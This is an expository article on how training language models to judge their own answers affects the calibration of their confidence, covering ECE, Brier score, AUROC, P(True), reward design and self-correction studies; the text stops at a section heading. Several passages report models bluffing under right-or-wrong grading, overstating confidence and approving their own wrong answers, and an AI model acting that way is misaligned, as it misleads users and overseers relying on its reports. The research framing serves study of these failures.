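# Training language models to judge whether their own answers are correct, and what it does to the calibration of their confidence

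## Confidence, correctness and how calibration is measured

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step the network computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the software uses these probabilities to pick one. Developers first train the network on a very large body of text, then train it further to answer questions, write code and carry out tasks. The model's wrong answers tend to read as fluently as its right ones, so a person who relies on an answer, or a program that acts on it, also needs an estimate of how likely it is to be correct.

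The model can express its confidence that an answer is correct as a number. This number is useful if it matches how often the model is right, so that about 70% of the answers given 70% confidence are correct. Statisticians call this agreement calibration, and they studied it in weather forecasts long before anyone applied it to language models.

Researchers now also train models to judge their own answers. Whether this makes a model's confidence trustworthy depends on what the training improved. A model may judge answers well, rank its right answers above its wrong ones, or state probabilities that match outcomes, and it can do any one of these while failing at another. Published figures often don't distinguish between these abilities, and some reports include no calibration figures. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) reviewed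 the public reports on nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They found scores on dozens of benchmarks but no calibration figures, though they allow that they may have missed isolated cases.

### Where to read a model's confidence

Any measurement of calibration needs a correctness label, which marks the model's answer as right or wrong based on a reference answer, a test or a grader. In mathematics, a program compares the final result with the known one, and in coding, it runs the unit tests. Essays and advice have no agreed check, so most of the research uses questions with short answers.

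A self-check is any step in which a model judges whether its own answer or action is correct. A self-check that ends in a plain yes or no is a verdict. Verdicts can be scored for accuracy but not for calibration, because they include no probability to compare with how often the model is right. Their accuracy can also be misleading. For example, if a model is right 90% of the time and answers "yes" to every self-check, its verdicts are 90% accurate even though it never catches an error.

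Probabilities can come from four places. The oldest in this literature is the answer-token probability, which is the probability the model assigned to the words of its answer as it wrote them. In *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020) multiplied the probabilities of the tokens in each candidate answer, then divided by the total over all candidates. The result depends on how an answer is worded as well as whether it is true. In one of their examples, the correct description of a person was "devoted", which received a probability of 0.04, while the near-synonym "dedicated" received 0.94. The product also shrinks as the answer gets longer, so researchers often take an average per token.

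P(True) avoids the wording problem. The researcher shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is correct, and measures the probability of "true" or "yes". *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) introduced the name. *EPICAR* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) divides the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no", which excludes any probability the model put on other words. It calls the result verbalized confidence, a term most other papers use for something else, so comparing numbers across papers requires checking the formula.

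Stated confidence is a probability that the model writes out as text ("I am 80% sure"). It requires no access to the model's internals, and it is the only one of the four that an ordinary user sees. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that it shifts with the phrasing of the prompt. It also conflates whether the network holds information about its own uncertainty with whether it can put that information into words.

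A hidden-state probe is a small classifier that predicts whether an answer is right from the model's internal activations rather than from the confidence it states in words. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) uses one of the simplest kinds, a weighted sum of the final layer's activations converted to a value between 0 and 1. Fitting the weights requires answers labeled correct or incorrect. A good probe shows that the network contains information about whether an answer is right, but the model may still write "I am certain" under a wrong answer.

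### Three measures

The usual measures of calibration all need two inputs for each answer, a confidence q between 0 and 1 and a label y that is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

Expected calibration error, or ECE, sorts the answers into bins of similar confidence, often ten. In each bin it takes the gap between the average confidence and the share of right answers, and it then averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it:

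ECE = sum over bins of (share of all answers in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

A calibration error of zero is perfect. The result depends on how the researcher draws the bins, and papers differ on this. Kadavath and colleagues put an equal number of predictions in each bin, while others divide the scale into equal widths. Without bins, a tiny change in confidence can change the error greatly. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) demonstrates this with a forecaster who assigns 0.5 to everything. For example, if a model always gets one question wrong and another right, confidence of 0.5 on both is perfectly calibrated, since half the answers are right. If its confidence shifts to 0.499 on the first and 0.501 on the second, the two values count as separate forecasts, each off by 0.499, so the error rises from zero to almost 0.5.

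The Brier score is the mean of (q − y)², the squared difference between confidence and outcome. Lower is better. Its great merit shows up in a line of algebra. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model gives it confidence q, the expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The second term does not depend on q, so the best choice is q = p. Unlike ECE, this score is therefore a proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is best when the forecaster reports the probability it believes.

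AUROC measures discrimination, the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Chance gives 0.5, and 1 means that every right answer ranks above every wrong one. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence values, so a model that puts 0.99 on all its right answers and 0.95 on all its wrong ones scores 1, even though 0.95 is far too high for wrong answers.

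### Ten answers

Suppose three models each answer ten questions and get six right. Model A gives every answer a confidence of 0.9, and Model B gives every answer 0.6. Model C gives 0.8 to five answers, four of which are right, and 0.4 to the other five, two of which are right.

| Model | Confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 on all ten | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.6 on all ten | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
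| C | 0.8 on five, 0.4 on five | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |

Model A is overconfident by 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.30, which is its ECE. Its Brier score is (6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.33. Model B has an ECE of zero, but its confidence doesn't help identify the four wrong answers. Model C also has an ECE of zero, because it gets four out of five answers right at 0.8 confidence and two out of five at 0.4, but its confidence gives some information about which answers are right. There are 24 ways to pair one of its right answers with a wrong one. The right answer has the higher confidence in 12 pairs, the two tie in 10, and the wrong answer has the higher confidence in 2. Counting each tie as half gives an AUROC of (12 + 5) / 24 = 0.71.

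The Brier score separates all three models because it measures both calibration and discrimination. A forecaster who knows only that 60% of the answers are right can score no better than 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Model A's miscalibration adds 0.3² = 0.09, which brings its score to 0.33. Model C scores 0.20, which is 0.2² = 0.04 below 0.24, because it moves its forecasts 0.2 up or down from the average in the right direction.

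A low ECE on its own does not show that a model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) gives the example of a classifier that outputs "cat" at 0.7 for each of ten pictures, seven of which are cats. *JUCAL* (2026) describes a classifier that ignores its input and still reaches an ECE of zero. Real experiments can produce a similar result unintentionally. Temperature scaling, a common repair for overconfidence, divides the model's raw scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities. In *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025), the fitted constants were mostly between 5 and 10, which pushed all the confidences towards average accuracy. This lowered ECE but did not improve how well the confidences separated right answers from wrong ones.

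### The constant forecast as the yardstick

Model B is a useful standard of comparison because it always forecasts the base rate, meaning the model's overall share of right answers, which takes no insight into any particular answer. If the base rate is p, this constant forecast has a Brier score of p(1 − p). The standard way to compare a model with the constant is the Brier skill score, which is 1 minus the ratio of the model's Brier score to the constant's. Nel (2025) uses it in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* Model C's skill score is 1 − 0.20/0.24, or about 0.17, and Model A's is about −0.38. Forecasting research makes the same comparison, since a constant can score well wherever most events turn out the same way. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) applies it to 3,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket.

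This measure is quite strict when applied to a trained language model. Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to answer HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several passages, and rewarded it only for correct answers. The model got 63.0% right, and they then measured its confidence in several ways. The last row of the table is calculated from the accuracy.

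| Source of confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Answer-token probability | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| Hidden-state probe | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.55 |
| Constant forecast of 0.63 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.50 |

The stated confidence behaves like Model A, with the same figures a model would get by writing 100% under every answer. The answer-token probability ranks the answers fairly well but is far too high. Damani and colleagues attribute this to the model settling on its answer while reasoning, so that the words are nearly certain by the time it writes the answer out. The probe looks good on ECE alone, but its Brier score is slightly worse than the constant's.

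A model's Brier score should be compared with the score it would get by always stating its own accuracy, p, as its confidence, which is p(1 − p). In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) instead use one baseline for every model. They put 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions to fifteen commercial models and collected their stated confidence. Their baseline is a guesser who picks one of four options at random and states 25% confidence, for a Brier score of 0.1875. Five of the fifteen models did worse, but the baseline assumes 25% accuracy and can mislead when a model's accuracy is different. A model with 50% accuracy could score 0.20, which is worse than the guesser but better than its own baseline of 0.25, while a model with 90% accuracy could score 0.15 and beat the guesser but not its own baseline of 0.09. The worst result, 0.367 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite,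 is worse than any model's own baseline could be, since p(1 − p) never exceeds 0.25. The most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 82.7%, scored 0.103 and beat its own baseline of 0.143. ffrench-Constant and colleagues also conclude that the most accurate model is not the best calibrated, but this rests on a comparison with Claude Opus 4.6, whose Brier score they also report as 0.103.

A constant confidence works only when someone knows the base rate. If Model B still reports 0.6 on harder questions, where it gets 30% right, its ECE is 0.30 and its Brier score is 0.30, compared with a Brier score of 0.21 for a constant confidence of 0.3. A model that has learned little more than its average accuracy on the training tasks will look well calibrated on those tasks and fail on new ones, so results on new tasks are more informative.

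### Three ways to train a model

Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest training method. Developers collect prompts with the responses they want, and adjust the network's weights to make each token of those responses more probable given everything before it. They do this by minimising the negative log-probability of the target response, summed over its tokens. The model learns to imitate the targets, whether they are solutions or verdicts on its own earlier answers. The procedure does not check whether the model could have produced a target solution unaided.

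Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, lets the model write its own responses. An automatic check grades each one, usually with 1 for right and 0 for wrong, and the training makes responses with above-average rewards more probable and the rest less so. The average has to come from somewhere. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, it comes from a group of responses to the same question. The model writes, say, eight responses. Each one's advantage, the number that sets the direction and strength of the update, is

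advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

When correct answers get a reward of 1 and wrong answers get 0, the group mean is the model's empirical success rate on a question, the share of its sampled answers that are correct. If seven of the eight answers are correct, each correct one gets an advantage of about 0.38 and the wrong one gets about −2.65. If all eight are correct, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

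Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, found that GRPO's division by the standard deviation harms calibration when the task is to state probabilities for chance events. On synthetic data with known probabilities, GRPO drove the forecasts to the extremes of the scale, with an ECE of 0.239. Without the division, the ECE was 0.002.

In self-distillation, a model learns from a copy of itself, usually one given privileged context such as a worked solution or the output of a failed test. This copy is called the teacher, and the model being trained, the student, is given only the question. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's at each token, so that the student writes more as if it had the extra context. The student gets feedback on every token, whereas RLVR gives a single reward for a whole response. STaR, a related but cruder method that Yeom and colleagues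 use as a baseline, samples answers from the model, discards those a checker finds wrong, and fine-tunes the model on the rest, so its training data contain no examples of the model being wrong.

### Why a reward for right answers leaves confidence untrained

Under the usual RLVR reward, an answer with probability p of being right receives p on average, while "I don't know" receives 0. Guessing therefore has a higher expected reward than abstaining whenever p is above zero. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove this for any test that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, and compare it to students bluffing in an exam. They asked a model for the first author's birthday, with the instruction to answer only if known, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts. A random date has about a 1 in 365 chance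 of being right, so under such grading it still scores higher on average than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they surveyed grade this way.

Stated confidence does not appear in the reward at all. A right answer earns 1 whether the model says it is "5% sure" or "certain", and a lucky guess earns as much as an answer the model gets right every time. GRPO even gives the guess more weight. If one response in eight is right, its advantage is about 2.65, seven times the 0.38 that each right response gets when seven in eight are right. Reinforcing rare successes strongly helps a model learn difficult problems, but the update reinforces a lucky guess as strongly as an equally rare success that came from sound reasoning.

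A model's confidence can change even when it is not trained directly. *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) points out that GRPO applies one advantage to every token of a response, regardless of which tokens contributed to the reward. Any expression of certainty in a response with a positive advantage therefore becomes more probable along with the rest. The probabilities of answer tokens also rise, even for wrong answers. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen3-8B's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98 as it trained on mathematics. Accuracy also improved, which would justify some of that rise, so they measured calibration error using only the bins in which confidence exceeded accuracy. That error grew from 0.312 to 0.362.

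Ma and colleagues also offer a proof that the 1-or-0 reward drives a model to put all its probability on a single response. The proof shows only that such a model reaches the maximum reward, but a model that spreads its probability over several right responses reaches it too. Still, the reward is highest for a model that puts no probability on wrong answers, and nothing in the reward favours a probability of 0.6 on an answer that is right 60% of the time.

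Training can shape a model's confidence only if the reward depends on it. Kalai and colleagues propose announcing a threshold t and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer, so that answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above t. At a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points, so to score well a model has to estimate roughly how likely its answer is to be right. Damani and colleagues include the model's stated confidence in the reward, using the Brier score.

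## What a model can tell about its own answers before it is trained to

Training a model to judge its own answers could give it a new ability or bring out one it already had. If the network already contains information about whether its answers are correct, training on a few tasks may be enough for the model to report it on others. If not, the model has to learn to judge its answers separately for each kind of task. Researchers therefore need to know how well models can judge their answers without this training.

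Much of the work on this question builds on a 2022 paper by Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, which introduced P(True). Their models had between 800 million and 52 billion parameters (the network's adjustable weights), and most had only been pretrained, not trained further as chat assistants. The models are long out of date, but researchers still use the paper's procedures.

### Asking whether an answer is true

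To measure P(True), the researcher first asks the model a question, such as who the first president of the United States was. The researcher then puts the question and the model's answer in a new prompt, with the options (A) True and (B) False, and records the probability the model assigns to "(A)". The prompt does not identify the answer as the model's own.

Kadavath and colleagues tried this on trivia, arithmetic, school maths problems, short Python programs and passages with a missing last word. The largest model gave noticeably higher values to its right answers than to its wrong ones, but the values were poorly calibrated and tended to be near 50%. Calibration improved when the prompt began with 20 solved examples, while AUROC changed much less. The examples came from the same test as the questions, so part of the improvement may have come from showing the model how often answers on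 that test are right.

The model also judged an answer better when it could see several of its own. The researchers sampled five answers, listed them in the prompt and asked whether one of them was correct. In their example, the question is who the third US president was, and the list reads James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson, John Adams, Thomas Jefferson, George Washington. The model has to judge "James Monroe", and the repeated "Jefferson" is a clue that Monroe is wrong. The gain was large on tasks with short answers and smaller on maths solutions and code, perhaps because two correct programs can look different.

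Answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were right much more often than answers in general, and the difference grew with model size. Kadavath and colleagues took this as a sign that models improve faster at judging answers than at producing them. They also found that answers from smaller models were easier to classify as right or wrong, whichever model judged them. They suggest that a model's own answers are harder for it to classify because those answers may lie close to its boundary between right and wrong, or because it is overconfident about them.

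### Predicting success from the question alone

Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, before answering a question, the probability that they would get it right. They called this P(IK), for "I know". For each question they sampled 30 answers and counted the correct ones. If 20 were correct, the training data included 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know", so the target was the model's success rate across the samples, here two thirds. They added a small output layer to produce the probability and fine-tuned it together with the rest of the network.

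One version was trained only on trivia, and another on trivia, arithmetic, missing words and Python. The table gives AUROC and then the Brier score for the 52-billion-parameter model. A question counts as known if the model gets it right in more than half of its samples.

| Test | Trained on trivia only | Trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 / 0.151 | 0.873 / 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 / 0.194 | 0.987 / 0.042 |
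| Missing words | 0.606 / 0.431 | 0.853 / 0.108 |
| Python | 0.687 / 0.164 | 0.881 / 0.109 |
| School maths (in neither training set) | 0.624 / 0.200 | 0.752 / 0.121 |

Discrimination can carry over to a new task even when calibration doesn't. On arithmetic, the version trained only on trivia is very good at ranking questions by how likely it is to answer them correctly, but its Brier score is more than four times what it would be after training on arithmetic. On missing words, its score is far worse than the 0.25 that a constant forecast of 50% would get, because it gives nearly every question a low probability of being answered correctly. On school maths, it is mostly underconfident, while the version with broader training is overconfident. The Brier scores on school maths make both versions look better than they are, because the model fails most of the problems and low forecasts therefore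 score well.

P(IK) responded sensibly to new information. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, the model gave a P(IK) of 18%. This rose to 78% when the prompt included the Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame, although the model had been trained only on questions without any accompanying text. It is less clear how much P(IK) reflects what this particular model knows rather than how hard a question is for any model.

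### Stated confidence in chat models

Developers usually turn a pretrained model into a chat assistant with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains it to give responses people prefer. This concentrates its probability on a few responses. Kadavath and colleagues found that RLHF models looked badly miscalibrated, but that temperature scaling with a single constant of 2.5 largely corrected this on three tests.

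Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, instead asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 1, Claude 2 and Llama-2-70B-Chat to state their confidence as a number. Many chat models did not expose their token probabilities, so the researchers estimated them by sampling ten answers and taking the share that agreed with the most common one. On trivia, GPT-4's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.024, compared with 0.078 for the sampled share. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around popular misconceptions, stated confidence had an ECE of 0.350 and the sampled share 0.445. Asking GPT-4 for four guesses with a probability for each lowered the error to 0.198. On GPT-3.5, P(True) did worse than both the sampled share and stated confidence.

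Stated confidence wasn't always better than the sampled share, and its advantage was mostly in calibration. Claude 1's stated confidence had the higher ECE on two of the three tests. With Llama-2 on trivia, asking for a number cut ECE from 0.151 to 0.071, but the Brier score worsened from 0.156 to 0.186, even after Tian and colleagues applied temperature scaling to both sets of confidences. The stated numbers were closer to the right level on average but separated right answers from wrong ones less well.

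More recent chat models still overstate their confidence. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models from 2024 and 2025 with a preregistered analysis plan. The models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. They were most overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on some easy ones. In one test, the models guessed a person's age at death from their sex and current age, then stated the probability that the guess was within a given margin. When the margin was one year, their average confidence was 34.2%, while the true probability, based on US life tables, was 9.6%.

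### What reasoning training changed

Reasoning models write out their working at length before they answer, and often stop to recheck a step. In *Thinking Out Loud*, Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025) asked whether this makes the models' stated confidence more reliable. They compared a Qwen2.5 chat model with a Qwen2.5 model fine-tuned on reasoning text from the stronger DeepSeek-R1, and with a third model that had reinforcement learning after that fine-tuning. The table gives accuracy and ECE for the 32-billion-parameter versions. On the two factual tests, accuracy covers all the questions, but ECE covers only those the model attempted.

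| Test | Chat model | Fine-tuned on reasoning | With reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition maths) | 10% / 0.75 | 66% / 0.24 | 51% / 0.18 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 39% / 0.41 | 63% / 0.22 | 64% / 0.17 |
| LiveBench (logic puzzles) | 43% / 0.47 | 73% / 0.15 | 85% / 0.07 |
| SimpleQA (facts) | 5% / 0.62 | 7% / 0.70 | 7% / 0.62 |
| FreshQA (facts) | 35% / 0.44 | 36% / 0.48 | 36% / 0.44 |

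On the three reasoning tests, fine-tuning lowered ECE sharply and reinforcement learning lowered it further. Much of this improvement came from more accurate answers. If a model is overconfident at every level, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. By that calculation, average confidence on AIME was about 85% for the chat model and 90% after fine-tuning, so ECE fell at that stage because accuracy rose. Reinforcement learning then lowered average confidence to about 70%. Discrimination also improved, with AUROC on AIME rising from 0.70 to 0.81 after fine-tuning and 0.93 after reinforcement learning, though the test has only 60 problems, each run five times.

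On the factual questions that both the chat model and the reasoning models attempted, accuracy stayed at about 17%, while ECE rose from 0.59 to 0.64 after fine-tuning and fell to 0.60 after reinforcement learning. Over the two factual tests, the chat model left 2,492 questions unattempted, compared with 76 for the fine-tuned model and 63 after reinforcement learning. When the reasoning models attempted questions that the chat model had declined, they got fewer than 4% right. Model size seems to matter, because DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, had an ECE of 0.32 on SimpleQA, compared with 0.52 for the chat model DeepSeek-V3, and was also more accurate.

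The life-expectancy test offers some evidence that reasoning models state better-calibrated probabilities even when their answers are no better. Michael and colleagues found an average ECE of 0.037 for five reasoning models and 0.150 for six chat models, although the two groups scored almost the same. But the groups differ in much besides reasoning training. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) also reports that prompting a model to reason longer can inflate its stated confidence.

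### Whether judging is easier than answering

Many methods that train a model on its own judgements assume that checking an answer is easier than producing one. This is clearly true of equations, which can take many steps to solve but whose solutions can be checked by substitution. When the answer to a factual question is a name, the model only has to choose between yes and no to judge it, but has to produce every token to give it. *Mind the Gap* (2024) defines a measure called the generation-verification gap, which is roughly how much a model's average answer improves when its own scores are used to favour some answers over others. The gap is zero if the scores are unrelated to the quality of the answers.

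Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, invented facts, such as a cure for a disease that doesn't exist, and fine-tuned eight open models on paraphrases of them. In every model family, the ability to confirm the right answer and reject a wrong one appeared before the ability to produce the right answer. It also held up better when the models were then trained on unrelated facts. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash showed a similar pattern on share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers, though the gap between judging and producing closed for facts that are widely written about. However, when the researchers changed a fact and trained the models on the new version, the models gave the new answer but still accepted the old one as correct too.

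The researchers supplied the wrong answers in these experiments. When a model checks its own work, a wrong answer is one that the same network has just rated as the most plausible, or close to it. If the network has learned a false fact, it will tend both to write it and to approve it. Showing the model five of its own answers won't help if all five contain the same mistake. The main objection to relying on self-checks is therefore that a model is least likely to catch its most confident errors.

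Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, tested six open models that read both images and text on questions about medical images. On average, the models approved 71.0% of their own wrong answers. The researchers then had every model judge wrong answers from all six, without saying which model had written them. They adjusted for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were, and found that the odds of approval were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the judge had made the error itself. Hiding the answer and having the model solve the problem again helped little, because in 79.0% of cases it repeated the same error or one compatible with it. Medical images are an especially hard case, and false approvals were 22 to 34 percentage points less common on general images.

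They reduced the problem by changing what the model had to check. The model first proposes a rival answer and identifies a visible detail that would distinguish the two. A fresh copy then looks for that detail without seeing either answer, and the verdict depends on what it finds. This cut false approvals by 14.6 percentage points compared with the best method that only hid the answer. It restores some of the advantage of checking an equation, because the check is now easier than the original problem.

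Text models show a similar pattern. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 judged individual steps of difficult maths solutions. All three caught errors more easily in the work of Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught errors least often in its own work. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models correct an error that appears to come from a user but leave the same error in their own output.

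Authorship is only part of the explanation. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), a model judged wrong answers presented as someone else's and could then replace them. It changed 99% of the unrelated answers but only 75% of the most plausible ones. The same paper found that a hidden-state probe was better than stated confidence and answer probabilities at predicting which self-checks would succeed. Using a second model gives only partial protection. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

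### Correcting answers without outside feedback

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that models became less accurate when they reviewed their answers for problems and then answered again. A model that can judge its answers should be able to improve them this way. GPT-4 fell from 95.5% to 91.5% on school maths after one round of review and to 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5 fell from 75.8% to 38.1% on a multiple-choice test of common sense after one round. On school maths, GPT-3.5 kept its original answer about three quarters of the time, and when it changed an answer, it was more likely to replace a right one with a wrong one than to correct a mistake.

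Earlier papers had reported gains from revision because they used the correctness label to decide when to stop revising. With the label, a model revises only its wrong answers, so revision can't lower its score, and on a multiple-choice test even random second guesses would raise it. Huang and colleagues reproduced those gains with the label, but the gains disappeared when they removed it. They also compared a debate between copies of GPT-3.5 with a majority vote, using nine answers for each. On school maths, the vote scored 88.2% and the debate 83.0%.

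How much revision lowered scores depended on the prompt. Asking a model to find problems with its answer implies that there are some. When Huang and colleagues asked GPT-4-Turbo to verify whether its answer was correct, its maths score went from 91.5% to 91.0%, a difference of one question out of 200. Revision brought no gain with any of their prompts, but all of these models date from 2023 or earlier.

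Later work trained models to check and correct themselves. According to the summary in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026), a method called S²R used reinforcement learning to produce useful self-correction where supervised fine-tuning had not, while with another method, ReVISE, further revision made answers worse under some conditions. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that, after training on verification, even small models judged their own solutions much more accurately and also judged another model's solutions better.

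These gains are in verdicts and corrections rather than in calibration. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) examined 15,282 reasoning traces from 15 models and found that reasoning training consistently increased both self-correction and admissions of uncertainty. But those admissions were a poor guide to the models' errors, since they often had no relation to correctness or a negative one. Well-calibrated confidence was among the strongest signs that an answer was right.

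## Fine-tuning a model on its own right and wrong answers

The simplest way to train a self-check is to grade a model's answers and fine-tune the model to say which of them were right. This takes four steps:

1. The model answers questions for which the developer has reference answers.
2. A grader marks each answer right or wrong.
3. A new prompt shows the question with the model's answer and asks "Is the answer correct?"
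4. Fine-tuning makes "yes" more probable after the right answers and "no" more probable after the wrong ones.

The loss in step 4 should cover only the "yes" or "no". If it also covered the answer, the model would learn to write its own mistakes. After training, asking the model the same question gives its P(True).

In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (2024), Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues tested this recipe on open LLaMA-2 and Mistral models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the models on about 20,000 examples from 16 existing datasets with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. They tested the models on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, with the answer options removed. Their weakest fine-tuned model separated its right answers from its wrong ones better than any model they had only prompted,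 including newer LLaMA-3 models. They report that a thousand graded examples are enough to beat methods that need no training.

They also left the network unchanged and fitted a probe to the hidden states of its last layer. This beat the untrained methods on multiple-choice questions, but when the model had to write its own answer, good results required changing the network's internal features. Models could also learn to judge answers written by other models, so the training may teach a general sense of which answers look right for a question more than knowledge of the model's own limits.

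### What the loss rewards

The labels contain only "yes" and "no", yet training on them can teach a model to give a probability of 0.7. Take a group of answers that the model cannot tell apart, and let p be the share of them that are right. If the model gives "yes" a probability of q after each of these answers, and "no" a probability of 1 − q, its average loss is

L(q) = −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)

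This is the cross-entropy between the labels and the model's prediction. Its slope is

dL/dq = −p/q + (1 − p)/(1 − q)

which is negative when q is below p, zero when q equals p and positive when q is above p. The loss is therefore lowest at q = p, which makes cross-entropy a proper scoring rule, like the Brier score. If 70% of the answers are right, the average loss is 0.611 at q = 0.7, compared with 0.693 at 0.5, 0.765 at 0.9 and 1.389 at 0.99. Cross-entropy punishes confident errors harder than the Brier score does, since the penalty for a wrong answer grows without limit as q approaches 1.

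The loss also rewards discrimination. Suppose the model learns to split the same group into two halves, one with 90% right answers and one with 50%. If it assigns a probability of 0.9 to each answer in the first half and 0.5 to each answer in the second, its average loss falls from 0.611 to 0.509.

This result holds at the lowest possible loss on the training answers. A trained model may not reach that minimum, and even if it does, the result may not hold for new answers. With enough weights, a network can memorise which training answers were right and push its probabilities towards 0 and 1. To guard against this, Kapoor and colleagues added a penalty for moving away from the original model's predictions. Averaged over six models, ECE was 0.299 without the penalty and 0.108 with it, while AUROC hardly differed (0.702 and 0.716). Both versions were trained on the same labels with the same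 proper scoring rule, so the scoring rule alone did not ensure calibration.

### Loops that keep only the right answers

Many developers follow *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) in fine-tuning a model only on its right answers to make it better at solving problems. *STaR* shows a model about ten worked examples, then has it write out its reasoning for every question in a training set. It fine-tunes the original model on the reasoning that reached the right answer, and uses the resulting model to generate the next batch. Trained this way, the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J scored 72.5% on a test of common sense, close to the 73.0% of a fine-tuned model 30 times larger.

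A question that the model always gets wrong contributes nothing to this loop. Zelikman and colleagues therefore gave the model the correct answer to such questions as a hint and had it write reasoning that led to that answer. They then removed the hint and trained on the result as if the model had produced it without help. This adds hard questions to the training data, but still only with right answers. If a developer added "Is the answer correct?" to such data, every label would be "yes", and the loss would be lowest at P(yes) = 1 regardless of the model's real accuracy.

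Such a loop may plausibly make a model overconfident, but the evidence often cited for this is indirect. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) had two open models answer the MMLU questions, comment on their own answers and revise them over several rounds. ECE rose as the rounds went on, and by the fifth round the answers with the highest confidence were less accurate than at the start. However, each round only added text to the prompt and left the models' weights unchanged, so the result concerns repeated revision, not repeated training. The researchers also fine-tuned both models once on a dataset of corrected answers before putting them through the same rounds. This improved calibration in Llama-2-7B-chat and worsened it in a DeepSeek reasoning model.

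Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, retrained Qwen3-1.7B on its own answers without checking whether they were right. In each of five rounds, the model answered 3,000 trivia questions and then trained on its answers. On a separate multiple-choice test, accuracy and AUROC barely changed, going from 57.3% to 56.7% and from 0.711 to 0.704. The researchers had first corrected the model's overconfidence with temperature scaling, and relative to that baseline, its confidence ended 0.049 too high. The damage was greatest on the fifth of questions where the model was most confident, with accuracy falling from 86.7% to 80.0%.

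Self-training need not have this effect. If a model trains on answers y sampled exactly from its own distribution p(y), the average update is

sum over y of p(y) × ∇ log p(y) = ∇ (sum over y of p(y)) = ∇ 1 = 0

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights. On average, the model stays where it is. Sumit and colleagues traced most of the rise in confidence to training on each answer twice, and the rest to a sampling setting that left out unlikely tokens. When they removed both, the spread of the model's probabilities on its own answers stayed flat for all five rounds, though they ran this version only once.

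If a correctness filter restricts the sum to right answers, the result is the gradient of the model's probability of being right, so training pushes the model toward answering correctly more often. Zelikman and colleagues point out that their loop approximates reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The loop shares that reward's drawback of ignoring confidence. How much harm this does has to be measured with the filter in place.

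### Adding the wrong answers back

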